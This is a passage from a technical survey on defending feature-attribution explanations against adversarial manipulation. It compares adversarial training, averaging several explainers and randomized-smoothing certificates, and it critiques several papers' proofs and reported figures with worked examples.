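where $H_i$ is the gradient of feature $i$'s score. A positive average doesn't guarantee that the ranking survives. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\|H_i - H_j\| = 2$, a gap of 0.15 can shrink steadily to −0.05 at the end of the line, and the features swap, yet the average gap is still 0.05. The claim that the objective is equivalent to a min-max problem is also loose. Its proof replaces one measure of the Hessian with another because both reach zero together, but away from zero they can differ.

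The main tests on tabular data used Adult (census records for predicting income), Bank (records from a bank's marketing campaign) and COMPAS. The attacker had full access to the network. One attack was designed to push features out of the top eight, and the other to maximize the distance between the original and manipulated attributions. Each cell gives the share of the top eight features that stayed there under the first attack, followed by the share under the second.

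| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 87.6 / 87.7 | 83.0 / 94.0 | 84.2 / 99.7 |
| Weight decay | 91.7 / 91.8 | 82.4 / 85.9 | 87.7 / 99.4 |
| Softplus | 97.4 / 97.5 | 95.4 / 95.5 | 99.5 / 100.0 |
| Top-eigenvalue penalty (SSR) | 91.2 / 92.6 | 76.3 / 84.5 | 82.1 / 97.2 |
| Estimated Hessian penalty | 87.1 / 87.2 | 78.4 / 81.8 | 82.6 / 97.7 |
| Exact Hessian penalty | 89.6 / 89.7 | 81.9 / 85.6 | 77.2 / 96.0 |
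| Adversarial training | 68.4 / 91.4 | 80.0 / 88.4 | 84.2 / 90.5 |
| R2ET | 92.1 / 92.7 | 80.4 / 90.5 | 92.0 / 99.9 |
| R2ET, no Hessian penalty | 97.5 / 97.7 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 |
| R2ET, closest pairs only | 87.8 / 87.9 | 75.1 / 85.4 | 82.1 / 98.4 |
| R2ET, closest pairs, no Hessian penalty | 93.5 / 93.6 | 95.8 / 98.2 | 95.3 / 97.2 |

Under the ranking attack, adversarial training did worse than no defense on Adult and Bank and only matched having no defense on COMPAS. This is weak evidence against adversarial training in general, because the version tested saved compute by finding each altered input in a single search step, which is known to give erratic results. It also searched for inputs that changed the ranking but trained the network only to classify them correctly, so the training loss did not reward a stable ranking.

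The full R2ET objective didn't reliably beat an undefended network either, and on Bank it did worse. Softplus alone came first or nearly first on Adult and COMPAS and third on Bank, and it needs no new training objective. The data sets have 28, 18 and 16 features after encoding, so two random lists of eight features would overlap by 29%, 44% and 50% on average. Because chance overlap is this high, an 80% overlap on COMPAS shows less stability than it seems to.

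R2ET did better on images. On CIFAR-10, 66.5% of the top 50 pixels stayed in the top 50 after the ranking attack with no defense, 61.6% with adversarial training and 78.0% with the closest-pairs version of R2ET. On pairs of MNIST digits, the figures were 59.0%, 56.0% and 85.3%. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* claims that R2ET retains accuracy, and its comparison was meant to use networks that predicted about equally well.

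### Is adversarial training on predictions enough?

Many model owners already train against attacks on predictions, and this often makes explanations somewhat more stable too. Such adversarial training produced more stable attribution maps than ordinary training on all four of Chen and colleagues' data sets and all five of Ivankay and colleagues'. On the flower data set, it raised Kendall's correlation from 0.50 to 0.78, which was most of the gain achieved by IG-SUM-NORM, which reached 0.80.

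Adversarial training doesn't always make explanations more robust. On SVHN, the ART paper's adversarially trained network kept 40% of its top pixels under attack, compared with 60% for the ordinary network. Ivankay and colleagues trained the same MNIST network from seven kinds of random starting weights and attacked its plain gradient maps. The adversarially trained versions all reached about 99% accuracy and resisted attacks on predictions about equally well, but their top-50 intersection ranged from 11% to 40%. For two kinds of starting weights, it was lower than after ordinary training. AAT was steadier, at 30% to 39%, but even at its best an attacker could displace most of the top pixels.

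Kamath and colleagues, who proposed the LENS measure, found that adversarially trained networks have more stable attributions on smaller data sets but that the advantage disappears on larger ones. The rise from 8% to 81% that *FAR* reports on Restricted ImageNet seems to contradict this. But *FAR* used a different measure, and Restricted ImageNet, though its images are large, is a subset with few classes.

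There is reason to expect adversarial training to protect explanations only partly. It limits how much the loss can change. That change is the sum of the attributions to the loss, and large changes to individual pixels' attributions can cancel in a sum. Conversely, the ART paper links stable explanations to robust predictions. Under a method that satisfies completeness, the attributions to a class score add up to that score, so if no set of attributions changes much in total, the score can't change much either.

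Stable explanations don't guarantee robust predictions. AAT's maps were stable, but its accuracy under attacks on predictions was 0.0% on MNIST, 0.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.02% on Restricted ImageNet. Pearson correlation ignores scale, so all the scores in a map can double along with the class score without worsening the training objective. Protecting both explanations and predictions requires training for both, as AdvAAT does.

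In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues studied a different weakness of adversarial training. They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette using ordinary training, adversarial training, or adversarial training with a smoothing block. After an early layer, this block blurs the feature maps with a Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred channels with learned weights and adds the result to the original signal.

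Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable under random input noise. But it worsened relative output stability, the change in the map divided by the change in the network's raw scores, where lower is better. For plain gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST, the score was 11.0 with ordinary training, 13.1 with adversarial training, and 11.8 with adversarial training plus the smoothing block. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 2.33, 2.55 and 2.54. Adding the block improved the score in all six combinations of data set and explainer, but ordinary training scored best in every one.

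A worse ratio doesn't necessarily mean worse maps. Adversarial training is designed to make the raw scores change less, which shrinks the denominator, so the ratio can rise even if the maps move no more than before. These tests also used random noise, not an attacker. In a survey, 65 people rated the smoothed network's maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. This is encouraging, but it also calls for care, because people might trust maps that are wrong.

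### What the training costs

Training against attacks on explanations generally lowers accuracy more on harder images. On MNIST, no method lost more than about a point. On CIFAR-10, ART lost 5 points, AAT 16 and AdvAAT 18, while plain adversarial training in the same tests as AAT lost 10. Restricted ImageNet is an exception. AAT lost less than a point there and kept 91% of the top pixels, the best combination of accuracy and stable explanations in any of these tests, although AAT does not defend the predictions themselves.

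Bhusal and colleagues reported the largest loss of accuracy. On Imagenette, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with the smoothing block, yet the networks classified only 12% to 14% of attacked images correctly. The training attack changed each pixel by at most 1/255, far less than the 8/255 common on CIFAR-10, so a drop of 25 points probably reflects the training settings as well as the method.

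A stable explanation of a wrong prediction is of little use to a user. Chen et al. and Bhusal et al. scored stability only on images that the networks classified correctly, so readers have to compare the stability and accuracy figures to see this problem.

The inner step makes this training compute-intensive. For MNIST, Chen and colleagues used 40 search steps with 10 points each on the integration path, then 50 points for the weight update. Each update therefore needs about 450 gradients, all of which must be differentiated again, while ordinary training needs one. They also trained for four times as many updates. On larger images, they cut the search to seven steps with five points each, or about 85 gradients per update. Ivankay and colleagues started from a trained network and still used six Tesla V100 graphics cards.

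The other methods reduce computation by simplifying. ART uses three search steps and no integral. R2ET replaces the search with two backward passes per image, and ATEX uses only first derivatives. In tests so far, the methods that need less computation have been attacked less thoroughly, so it's hard to say how much protection they lose by simplifying.

These defenses have all been tested on images, tables or brain networks, and none on a text model. The inner step moves an input by tiny amounts, and a word can't change by 1/255. A trainer would have to search through word substitutions instead, computing a new attribution for each. Ivankay and colleagues point out that ART's comparison between gradient and input has no straightforward meaning for text or categorical data. Their own framework avoids that problem but needs a differentiable attribution, and they leave other explainers to future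 work.

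## Does combining several explanation methods help?

A model owner who can't retrain a network can run several explainers on the same prediction and combine their maps. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, proposed a plain average. They first rescale each map so that its scores add up to 1, since otherwise the explainer with the largest numbers would dominate. Then they average the $J$ maps pixel by pixel:

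$$\bar a = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} a^{(j)}$$

SmoothGrad averages one explainer over many noisy inputs, while this method averages different explainers on one input. Neither changes the network.

### Why the average moves less

Suppose three explainers each divide the credit for a prediction between a dog and the background. They give the dog 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, an average of 0.7. An attacker alters the image so that the first explainer gives the dog only 0.1, while the other two explanations stay the same. The first explainer's score drops by 0.7, so the average drops by a third of that, to 0.47, and the background is narrowly ahead. Adding a fourth explainer that gives the dog 0.7 both before and after the attack leaves the starting average at 0.7. The average then drops by only a quarter of 0.7, to 0.525, and the dog stays ahead.

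This assumes that the change to the image affects only one explainer. If it also lowers the dog's share by 0.5 in every other map, the average falls to 0.13 with three explainers and 0.15 with four, hardly better than the attacked map alone.

The general rule follows from a standard identity. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in map $j$ and $\bar\Delta$ the change in the average. Then

$$\|\bar\Delta\|^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|\Delta_j\|^2 - \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|\Delta_j - \bar\Delta\|^2$$

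The last term measures how differently the maps move. If they all move the same way, the term is zero and averaging gives no protection. The term is never negative, so the average can't be less stable than a typical member, but it can be less stable than the most stable one. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) combined explanations of three different models (a nearest-neighbor model, a random forest and a neural network) and found that the combination was about as stable as the three were on average.

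### An attack on the average itself

Rieger and Hansen tested their defense on 100 ImageNet photographs and a VGG-16 network, mostly with the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, which is meant to make one photograph's explanation map match another's. The attacker knew the network's weights, the explanation methods and each method's share in the average, but could change only the pixels.

Rieger and Hansen averaged the explanations from three methods: the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a relevance score back from the output layer by layer. They left Integrated Gradients out of the average because it took about thirty times as long as the others, but attacked it separately for comparison.

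The table shows how much closer each attack brought the map to the attacker's target. Zero means the attack achieved nothing. The last column gives the average squared change to the image.

| Explainer attacked | Gain in correlation with target | Gain in overlap of top 10% of pixels | Change to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
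| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

The average was clearly harder to manipulate than any single explainer, but a gain of 0.54 in correlation is still large, so Rieger and Hansen's description of the explanation as staying robust seems too strong. They also take the small change to the images as a sign that averaging removes vulnerabilities. It could equally mean that the attack on the average was weaker, because the attacker changed the images only about an eighth as much as in the attack on Guided Backpropagation. A fair comparison would allow the same amount of change in both attacks.

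Another of their tests copied an attack by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou that tries to remove all relevance from a square in the middle of the image. The square covered a quarter of the image and held 37% of the average map's relevance before the attack and 5% afterwards. The average map therefore kept 14% of the square's original relevance, compared with 1% to 6% for single explainers, but an attacker would still have hidden what was in the middle of the image.

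The advantage also varied by image. The pair's earlier paper, *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019), reports that the average was more robust than Guided Backpropagation "in the majority of cases".

### Does an attack on one explainer fool the others?

Rieger and Hansen also considered an attacker who doesn't know which explainer the defender will use. They manipulated images to fool Guided Backpropagation, then computed the maps with LRP. For most of the 100 images, the LRP map moved much less towards the target.

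*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) had already found low transfer, but for a different attack. Its attacker changes the network's prediction while keeping the map looking normal, so that a person checking the map notices nothing wrong. The paper tested four explainers on a ResNet:

- the plain gradient
- CAM, which builds its map from the network's deep layers
- MASK, which looks at how the prediction responds to changes in the input
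- RTS, which trains a second network to predict the map

On the explainer the attacker targeted, the map differed from the normal one by only 0.01 to 0.09. On the other explainers, it usually differed about as much as it did under an ordinary attack that ignored explanations. Images aimed at CAM were a partial exception, changing the MASK map by 0.18 and the RTS map by 0.13, compared with 0.28 and 0.22 for the ordinary attack.

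The paper suggested combining several explainers as a defense but warned that an attacker could optimize against all of them at once.

Wang and colleagues found that attacks transfer between explainers that depend on the same gradients. They altered 200 ImageNet photographs to change only the plain gradient map of a ResNet-50, but the changes also disturbed Integrated Gradients. They disturbed it more than they disturbed SmoothGrad or Uniform Gradient. An attacker can therefore save a lot of computation by attacking the gradient map instead of Integrated Gradients.

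The two-feature network $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows why this happens. Moving the input slightly, from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.50), flips the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) also flips, from (0.50, 0) to (0, 0.50), because the feature that is larger at the input is larger all along the straight line from the baseline. After rescaling, the average of these two explainers flips completely too. Adding SmoothGrad, which hardly moves, gives an average that goes from (0.84, 0.16) to (0.16, 0.84), so the top feature still changes.

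The findings of Rieger and Hansen and of Wang and colleagues are compatible. Rieger and Hansen counted an attack as transferring if it brought the second map closer to the attacker's target. By that measure, an attack that changed the map a lot without making it resemble the target would fail, although the changed map could still mislead a reader. Wang and colleagues instead measured the distance from the original map. They also argue that attacks transfer less when the network is smoother, so averaging should work better on a network with low curvature.

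A defender would do best to combine explainers that use different information. Rieger and Hansen left out Grad-CAM, a relative of CAM, because they included only explainers that earlier work had shown to be vulnerable. Adding it might have strengthened the average, but CAM itself can also be manipulated. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, attacked CAM maps were at a distance of 0.04 from the attacker's target and 0.50 from the original.

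Combining explanation methods helps less when an attacker can alter the network's weights. Rieger and Hansen note that this kind of manipulation, as in a 2019 attack by Heo, Joo and Moon, carries over to all the explainers tested.

### SHLIME: multiplying LIME by SHAP

Chauhan and colleagues combined LIME and SHAP to defend against scaffolded models. They used an F1 score to measure how well such a model recognizes an explainer's synthetic queries. The score combines the share of synthetic queries that the model flags with the share of flagged queries that are synthetic, and a perfect detector scores 1.

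Chauhan and colleagues repeated the COMPAS experiment with detectors of varying quality. LIME held up until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75 and then failed abruptly, while SHAP began to fail at around 0.5 but got worse only gradually. They hoped a combination would fail as late as LIME and as gradually as SHAP, so their method, SHLIME, multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score.

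On COMPAS, SHLIME's explanation accuracy (presumably the share of records on which race still ranked first) stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then declined more slowly than LIME's. This gain is modest because the owner of a scaffolded model has a strong incentive to build an accurate detector. The detector that Slack and colleagues built against LIME for COMPAS rarely, if ever, mistook a real person's record for a query.

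Multiplying the scores also seems a poor way to combine them. On a scaffolded model that fools LIME but not SHAP, LIME gives race a score of about 0 and the decoy a large one, while SHAP does the reverse. Both products are close to zero, so LIME's error cancels the evidence from SHAP. An auditor who looked at the two explanations separately would still see the large SHAP score for race.

Multiplying the LIME and SHAP scores also loses the direction of the effect. Chauhan and colleagues treat SHAP scores as lying between 0 and 1, but SHAP scores can be negative. If LIME gives race −0.42 and SHAP gives it −0.40, the product is +0.17, although both scores mean that race counted against the prediction.

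Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge two larger gaps. They built scaffolded models only against LIME and SHAP, not against SHLIME itself, and they did not check whether SHLIME works well on models that aren't designed to fool explainers. They reported results only for COMPAS. SHLIME also keeps the explainers' unrealistic queries, which other defenses try to make realistic.

*MESD* (2026) measures whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people, using a weighted average of explainers such as SHAP and LIME. It cites a 2020 paper by Bhatt, Weller and Moura as evidence that combining explanations reduces vulnerability to attack. Rieger and Hansen, however, describe that paper's aim as making explanations less complex.

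### Choosing the weights

A plain average gives an unstable explainer as much influence as a stable one. Suppose one map's squared change is 1 on average, another's is 0.25, and the two changes are unrelated. The squared change of the plain average is (1 + 0.25)/4 ≈ 0.31, which is worse than using the second map alone. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 reduce it to 0.04 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.20, which is better than either map alone.

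Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, compute such weights separately for every prediction. For stability, they solve

$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_\epsilon \Big\| \sum_i \omega_i\, \Delta_i(\epsilon) \Big\|^2 \quad \text{with } \omega_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

where $\Delta_i(\epsilon)$ is the change in explainer $i$'s map when random noise $\epsilon$ alters the input. This is a quadratic program, a kind of problem that standard software solves reliably. A weight of 1 on a single explainer is one of the allowed solutions, so the best combination can't be less stable than the most stable member. In practice, they estimate the expected change from 50 noisy copies, and they prove that the resulting loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ with $m$ copies.

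The experiment covered seven gradient-based explainers on 500 ImageNet images, with 200 new noisy copies per image. The table gives the average squared change in the map, and lower values mean the map is more stable.

| Network | Most stable single explainer | Plain average | Optimized weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.424 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 | 0.480 | 0.349 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.483 | 0.529 | 0.410 |
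| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.554 | 0.663 | 0.473 |

The plain average of the explanation methods was less stable than the best single method on four of the five networks. The average with optimized weights was the most stable on all five.

Guided Backpropagation was the most stable single explainer on the first three networks. Wang and colleagues had excluded it from their tests because it may not be sensitive to the model, so choosing weights for stability alone could favor an explainer that ignores what the network has learned. The method of Decker and colleagues also allows weights to be chosen for faithfulness, or for both stability and faithfulness. They measure faithfulness with infidelity, which compares the scores of randomly blurred parts of an image with the resulting drop in the network's output. In a separate test with seven explainers on DenseNet-121,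 infidelity (lower is better) was 2.66 for the plain average, 2.68 for weights chosen for stability, 2.51 for weights chosen for both, and 2.39 for weights chosen for faithfulness.

On ResNet-18, adding explainers lowered the average change from 0.52 with two to 0.43 with three, but the change leveled off at 0.41 from five onwards. Mixing types also helped a little. Three gradient-based explainers scored 0.65, three that only query the model 0.49, and all six together 0.46.

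None of these tests involved an attacker. The theory assumes the weights stay fixed while the input changes, but a real system would compute new weights for a manipulated image. Since the best weights varied from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between images, an attacker might be able to change the weights as well as the maps. Finding the stability weights took 8 to 37 seconds per prediction, depending on the network, compared with about one second for the faithfulness weights. Decker and colleagues warn that a weakness shared by all the explainers can carry over to the combination.

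### What does an averaged score mean?

Explanation methods can disagree because they measure different things. For example, the model $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2$ outputs 1.5 at the input (2, 1). Its gradient there is (0, 0.5), because a small change to the first feature has no effect. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of (0, 0), gives (1, 0.5), because the first feature contributed two-thirds of the output. Rescaled to sum to 1, the maps are (0, 1) and (0.67, 0.33), and their average is (0.33, 0.67).

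The average gives the second feature twice as much credit as the first. This misrepresents both where the output came from and what a small change would do, although each original map correctly described one of the two.

Rieger and Hansen's theoretical argument for averaging doesn't address this problem. They assume that each image has one true explanation, which each explainer estimates with some error. The average is then at least as close to the truth as a typical member, by the same identity as before. If the explainers measure different things, there is no single truth for the average to approach. Rieger and Hansen also compared the maps with regions that ten people had marked as important in 90 images. The average's cosine similarity was 0.63 to 0.66 across three networks, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients. But a map can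 match what people find important without matching what the network used.

Rescaling also removes guarantees that the original scores had. Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores add up to a particular difference in the model's output, but after rescaling they always add up to 1. Decker and colleagues also take absolute values, so a feature that counted against the prediction looks the same as one that supported it. *MESD* keeps the signs, but then opposite scores can cancel. If SHAP gives a feature +0.3 and LIME gives it −0.3, an equal-weight average is zero, the same as for a feature that both methods score as zero.

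## Can it be proved that an explanation will not change much?

The tests so far measured how far particular attacks moved an explanation, but a better attack may always move it further. A certificate guarantees a limit on how much the explanation can change under any input change up to a stated length, including changes no one has tried. Length here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values. The curvature bounds of Dombrowski and colleagues are certificates of this kind, but for deep networks they are usually too loose to exclude anything. Most certificates that produce usable numbers rely on randomized smoothing, which averages an explanation over random noise added to the input.

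### Why averaging limits the change

Take a model with one feature $x$ and output $|x|$. Its gradient $s(x)$ is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, so it jumps at zero. Now replace the gradient with its average over uniform noise of half-width 0.5:

$$h(x) = \int_{x-0.5}^{x+0.5} s(t)\, dt$$

Moving the input from $x$ to $x + 0.05$ slides this window to the right. The old and new windows share 95% of their length, and the shared part contributes equally to both averages. Only the two ends differ:

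$$h(x + 0.05) - h(x) = \int_{x+0.5}^{x+0.55} s(t)\, dt \;-\; \int_{x-0.5}^{x-0.45} s(t)\, dt$$

Since $s$ always lies between −1 and 1, each integral lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The average therefore changes by at most 0.1. The model $|x|$ reaches this limit because its averaged gradient near zero is $2x$. Moving $x$ from 0.02 to −0.03 changes the average from 0.04 to −0.06.

The argument uses only the range of $s$, so it works for any model and any explainer with bounded scores. Wider noise gives a tighter limit, but the average then covers a larger neighborhood of the input.

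Uniform noise works much less well when the input has many features. If the noise fills a ball of radius 3.5 around a 784-pixel MNIST image and an attacker moves the image by 0.5, the old and new balls share only about 5% of their volume. In one dimension, with the same radius and shift, they would share 93%. Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies in a thin band around its middle, at right angles to the attacker's move, so even a short move puts most of that band outside the new ball.

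Gaussian noise gives a limit that doesn't depend on the number of features. For scores between 0 and 1 and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged score $\bar h$ satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h(x + \delta)\big) \;\ge\; \Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h(x)\big) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. A matching inequality limits how far the score can rise. Suppose a pixel has an averaged score of 0.9, $\sigma$ is 0.2 and the attacker's change has length 0.03. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ can fall by at most 0.15, to 1.13, and the score stays above 0.87.

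The number of features still matters, because it increases the length of an attack. An 8/255 attack on a 224 × 224 photograph has a length of about 12. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the inequality allows an attack of that length to lower a score from 0.9 to practically zero.

### Certifying the most important pixels

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, used this inequality to guarantee a minimum top-k intersection. Write $h_{[i]}$ for the $i$-th largest averaged score and $\rho$ for the greatest length of change that the attacker can make. At least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$ if

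$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(h_{[i]}\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \;\ge\; h_{[2K-i]}$$

The factor of 2 is there because the higher score can fall while the lower one rises.

For example, suppose five features have averaged scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30, and $K = 3$. To certify that at least two of the top three stay in the top three, we compare the second score with the fourth. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.03$, the left side is 0.84, which is more than 0.80, so the top two features will still outrank the fourth and fifth after any attack of that length. At least two of the original top three must then remain, because losing two would require the fourth and fifth to both enter the top three, ahead of at least one of the top two.

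A real system can only estimate the averages from a finite number of noisy copies, so it has to allow for error. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, 50 copies give an error margin of 0.395 on each score at 95% confidence. The condition could then hold only for scores at least 0.79 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces the margin to 0.031.

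Even with that many copies, plain SmoothGrad scores gave practically no guarantee, probably because dividing a gradient map by its largest value leaves most pixels near zero, with tiny gaps between them. Levine and colleagues therefore sparsify the map for each noisy copy before averaging, setting the highest-scoring pixels, a fixed share of the total, to 1 and the rest to 0. A pixel's average is then the fraction of noisy copies in which it ranked near the top, and these fractions are spread out enough to give a guarantee.

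A pixel's typical rank across the noisy copies also limits how far an attack can lower its rank in the averaged map. Suppose the sparsification keeps the top 10% of pixels, and a pixel ranks in that top 10% in at least half of the noisy copies. With $\sigma = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.03$ and 8,192 copies, the pixel is guaranteed to stay in the top 31% of the averaged map under any attack.

The guarantee helps a user who receives an image that someone may have altered. If the alteration was smaller than $\rho$, the map the user computes is certified to resemble the map of the original image.

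On ImageNet, however, Levine and colleagues certified explanations only against changes of length up to 0.03, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. In an ordinary image file, where each value has 256 possible levels, a change of that length can alter 58 of the 150,528 values by one level each. Their own attacks on MNIST had lengths of up to ten standard deviations of pixel brightness, or about 3 on the same scale.

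In a test on CIFAR-10, a slightly relaxed version of the sparsified map withstood attacks much better than SmoothGrad, but only about as well as a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. That variant's certificates were close to zero, so a weak certificate doesn't imply a weak defense. The attacker used 512 noisy copies while the defense used 8,192, which may have weakened the attack.

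### Certifying the direction of the whole map

*Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* aims for a guarantee on cosine similarity. Its noise is uniform over a ball, so the sliding-window argument applies. Let $M$ be the greatest length of the unsmoothed attribution, $V_S$ the volume of one ball, and $V_U$ the volume that belongs to only one of the two balls. The averaged attribution $h(x)$ can then move by a distance of at most $A = M V_U / V_S$. From this, the paper derives

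$$\cos\big(h(x), h(\tilde x)\big) \;\ge\; \frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2 + A^2}}$$

The limit $A$ is correct, but the formula for the cosine similarity is not. The proof assumes that the attribution turns furthest when it moves at right angles to $h(x)$, but it can turn further if it also moves backwards. The model $|x|$ is a counterexample. Its averaged gradient is 0.04 at $x = 0.02$, and a shift of 0.05 gives $A = 0.1$, so the formula guarantees a cosine similarity of at least 0.37. But shifting $x$ to −0.03 changes the averaged gradient to −0.06, so the actual cosine similarity is −1.

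Simple geometry gives the right bound. If $A$ is smaller than $\|h(x)\|$, the cosine similarity is at least

$$\sqrt{1 - A^2 / \|h(x)\|^2}$$

If $A$ is larger, the attribution can reverse and the argument guarantees nothing.

This correction invalidates the paper's main results, which are guaranteed cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet. None of these guarantees holds, because $A$ is larger than $\|h(x)\|$ whenever the paper's formula gives less than 0.71.

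Some of the reported values are also higher than the paper's formula allows. The averaged attribution can't be longer than $M$, and for MNIST with a radius of 3.5 and an attack of length 0.5, the ratio $V_U/V_S$ is about 1.9. The formula can therefore give at most 0.46, but the three reported values are 0.51, 0.59 and 0.64.

The paper checked its bounds by attacking each of 10,000 test images 20 times, and no attack broke them. This shows the maps were fairly stable under one kind of attack, but it doesn't make up for the missing proof.

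The corrected formula isn't practical for photographs either. At best, it gives some guarantee for attacks with a length up to about 1.35 times the typical noise per input value. To cover the ImageNet attack of length 12, the noise on each pixel value would have to be about nine times the brightness range.

### Certifying each pixel separately

A single number for a whole map doesn't show which parts to trust, and a few unstable pixels can lower it. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately. The method computes a map for each of many noisy copies of the image and labels the top $K$% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant". If more than 75% of copies agree on a pixel's label, allowing for sampling error, the method certifies the label. Otherwise it abstains and colors the pixel gray.

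The inequality for Gaussian noise gives the length of attack that such a label withstands. The share of copies that agree starts above 0.75, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.75) = 0.674$. The majority can't flip until this value has fallen to zero, which takes a change of length

$$R = 0.674\,\sigma$$

With $\sigma = 0.15$, this radius is 0.10. Anani and colleagues also tested radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which need more noise.

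Their theorem is slightly too strong as stated. They claim that the certified output stays the same, but prove only that the majority does. A pixel with 76% agreement may drop to 51% after an attack, and the method would then abstain on it. An attacker within the radius can't turn a certified "important" into a certified "unimportant", but could turn parts of the map gray.

Anani and colleagues tested twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images that two of the classifiers had recognized with high confidence. They computed attribution maps for the input pixels and for each classifier's last spatial layer, where the maps are coarser.

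At the input, almost no pixels were certified for the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. The certificate therefore guarantees little about the gradient maps that most attack papers target. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and measures how the output changes, had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. Larger radii lowered the share for most explainers.

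A map can have a high share of certified pixels without being useful. At the last layer, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation had the most certified pixels, but their maps were nearly constant grid patterns. Anani and colleagues tested this by joining four photographs of different classes into one image and checking whether the certified "important" pixels fell in the right quarter. These two explainers did no better than chance.

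The share also counts pixels certified as unimportant, so when $K$ is 5%, an explainer can score well by consistently marking the background as unimportant while abstaining on every important pixel.

The method uses 100 noisy copies, far fewer than the other certificates, but it needs a complete map for each. RISE queries the network 6,000 times per map, so one certified RISE map takes 600,000 queries. The small number of copies also limits how strict the certificate can be. When Anani and colleagues raised the required agreement from 75% to 95%, no pixel passed. Even agreement among all 100 copies was not enough, because it would happen by chance 0.6% of the time if the true agreement were 95%, and the method allows an error rate of only 0.1%.

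### How the certified lengths compare with attacks

The table sets the three smoothing certificates side by side for ImageNet photographs.

| Certificate | What it limits | Length of change covered | Noisy copies per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Loss of pixels from the top 20% | 0.03 | 8,192 |
| *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness* | Angle between the two maps | None with the corrected formula (0.5 to 2.0 claimed) | 100,000 |
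| Anani and colleagues | Whether each pixel is in the top $K$% | 0.10 to 0.22 | 100 |

A change of one brightness level out of 255 to every value of a 224 × 224 color photograph has a length of 1.5, seven times the largest radius for which the guarantee holds. Even on small CIFAR-10 images, an 8/255 attack has a length of 1.7. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues used attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3, and these can have a length of 8.4.

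Each certificate also covers only the smoothed map, so a system that shows users the ordinary gradient map gets no guarantee. The certificates mostly don't cover warped images either, because these lie far from the original in pixel values.

The proofs also take the model as given. They can't protect an auditor from an owner who has built the model to give misleading explanations, because those explanations can be stable too.

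### Bounds that don't use noise

In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) derived limits on how much attributions can change for explainers that compare the model's output with and without a feature, such as LIME and KernelSHAP. The idea is easiest to see for Shapley values that replace absent features with fixed values. Suppose that changing the input by $\varepsilon$ never changes the model's output by more than $L\varepsilon$. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs. Each output changes by at most $L\varepsilon$, so each difference, and therefore the average, changes by at most $2L\varepsilon$.

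The network $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has $L = 1$. With zero as the filler, its Shapley values are (0.255, 0.245) at the input (0.50, 0.49) and (0.245, 0.255) at (0.49, 0.50). Each score moves by 0.01, within the limit of 0.028, whereas the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Shapley values are steadier here because they are computed from the network's output, which is continuous even where its gradient jumps. The two features still swap ranks, and in a deep network $L$ can be so large that the limit does not rule out any change in the scores.

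The same reasoning covers changes to the model. If two models never differ by more than $\eta$ on any input that the explainer queries, their Shapley values differ by at most $2\eta$. This bound does not prevent the attack of Slack and colleagues, because a scaffolded model can disagree completely with the discriminatory rule on synthetic records. For outputs between 0 and 1, $\eta$ can then be as large as 1, and the bound of 2 holds for any pair of models.

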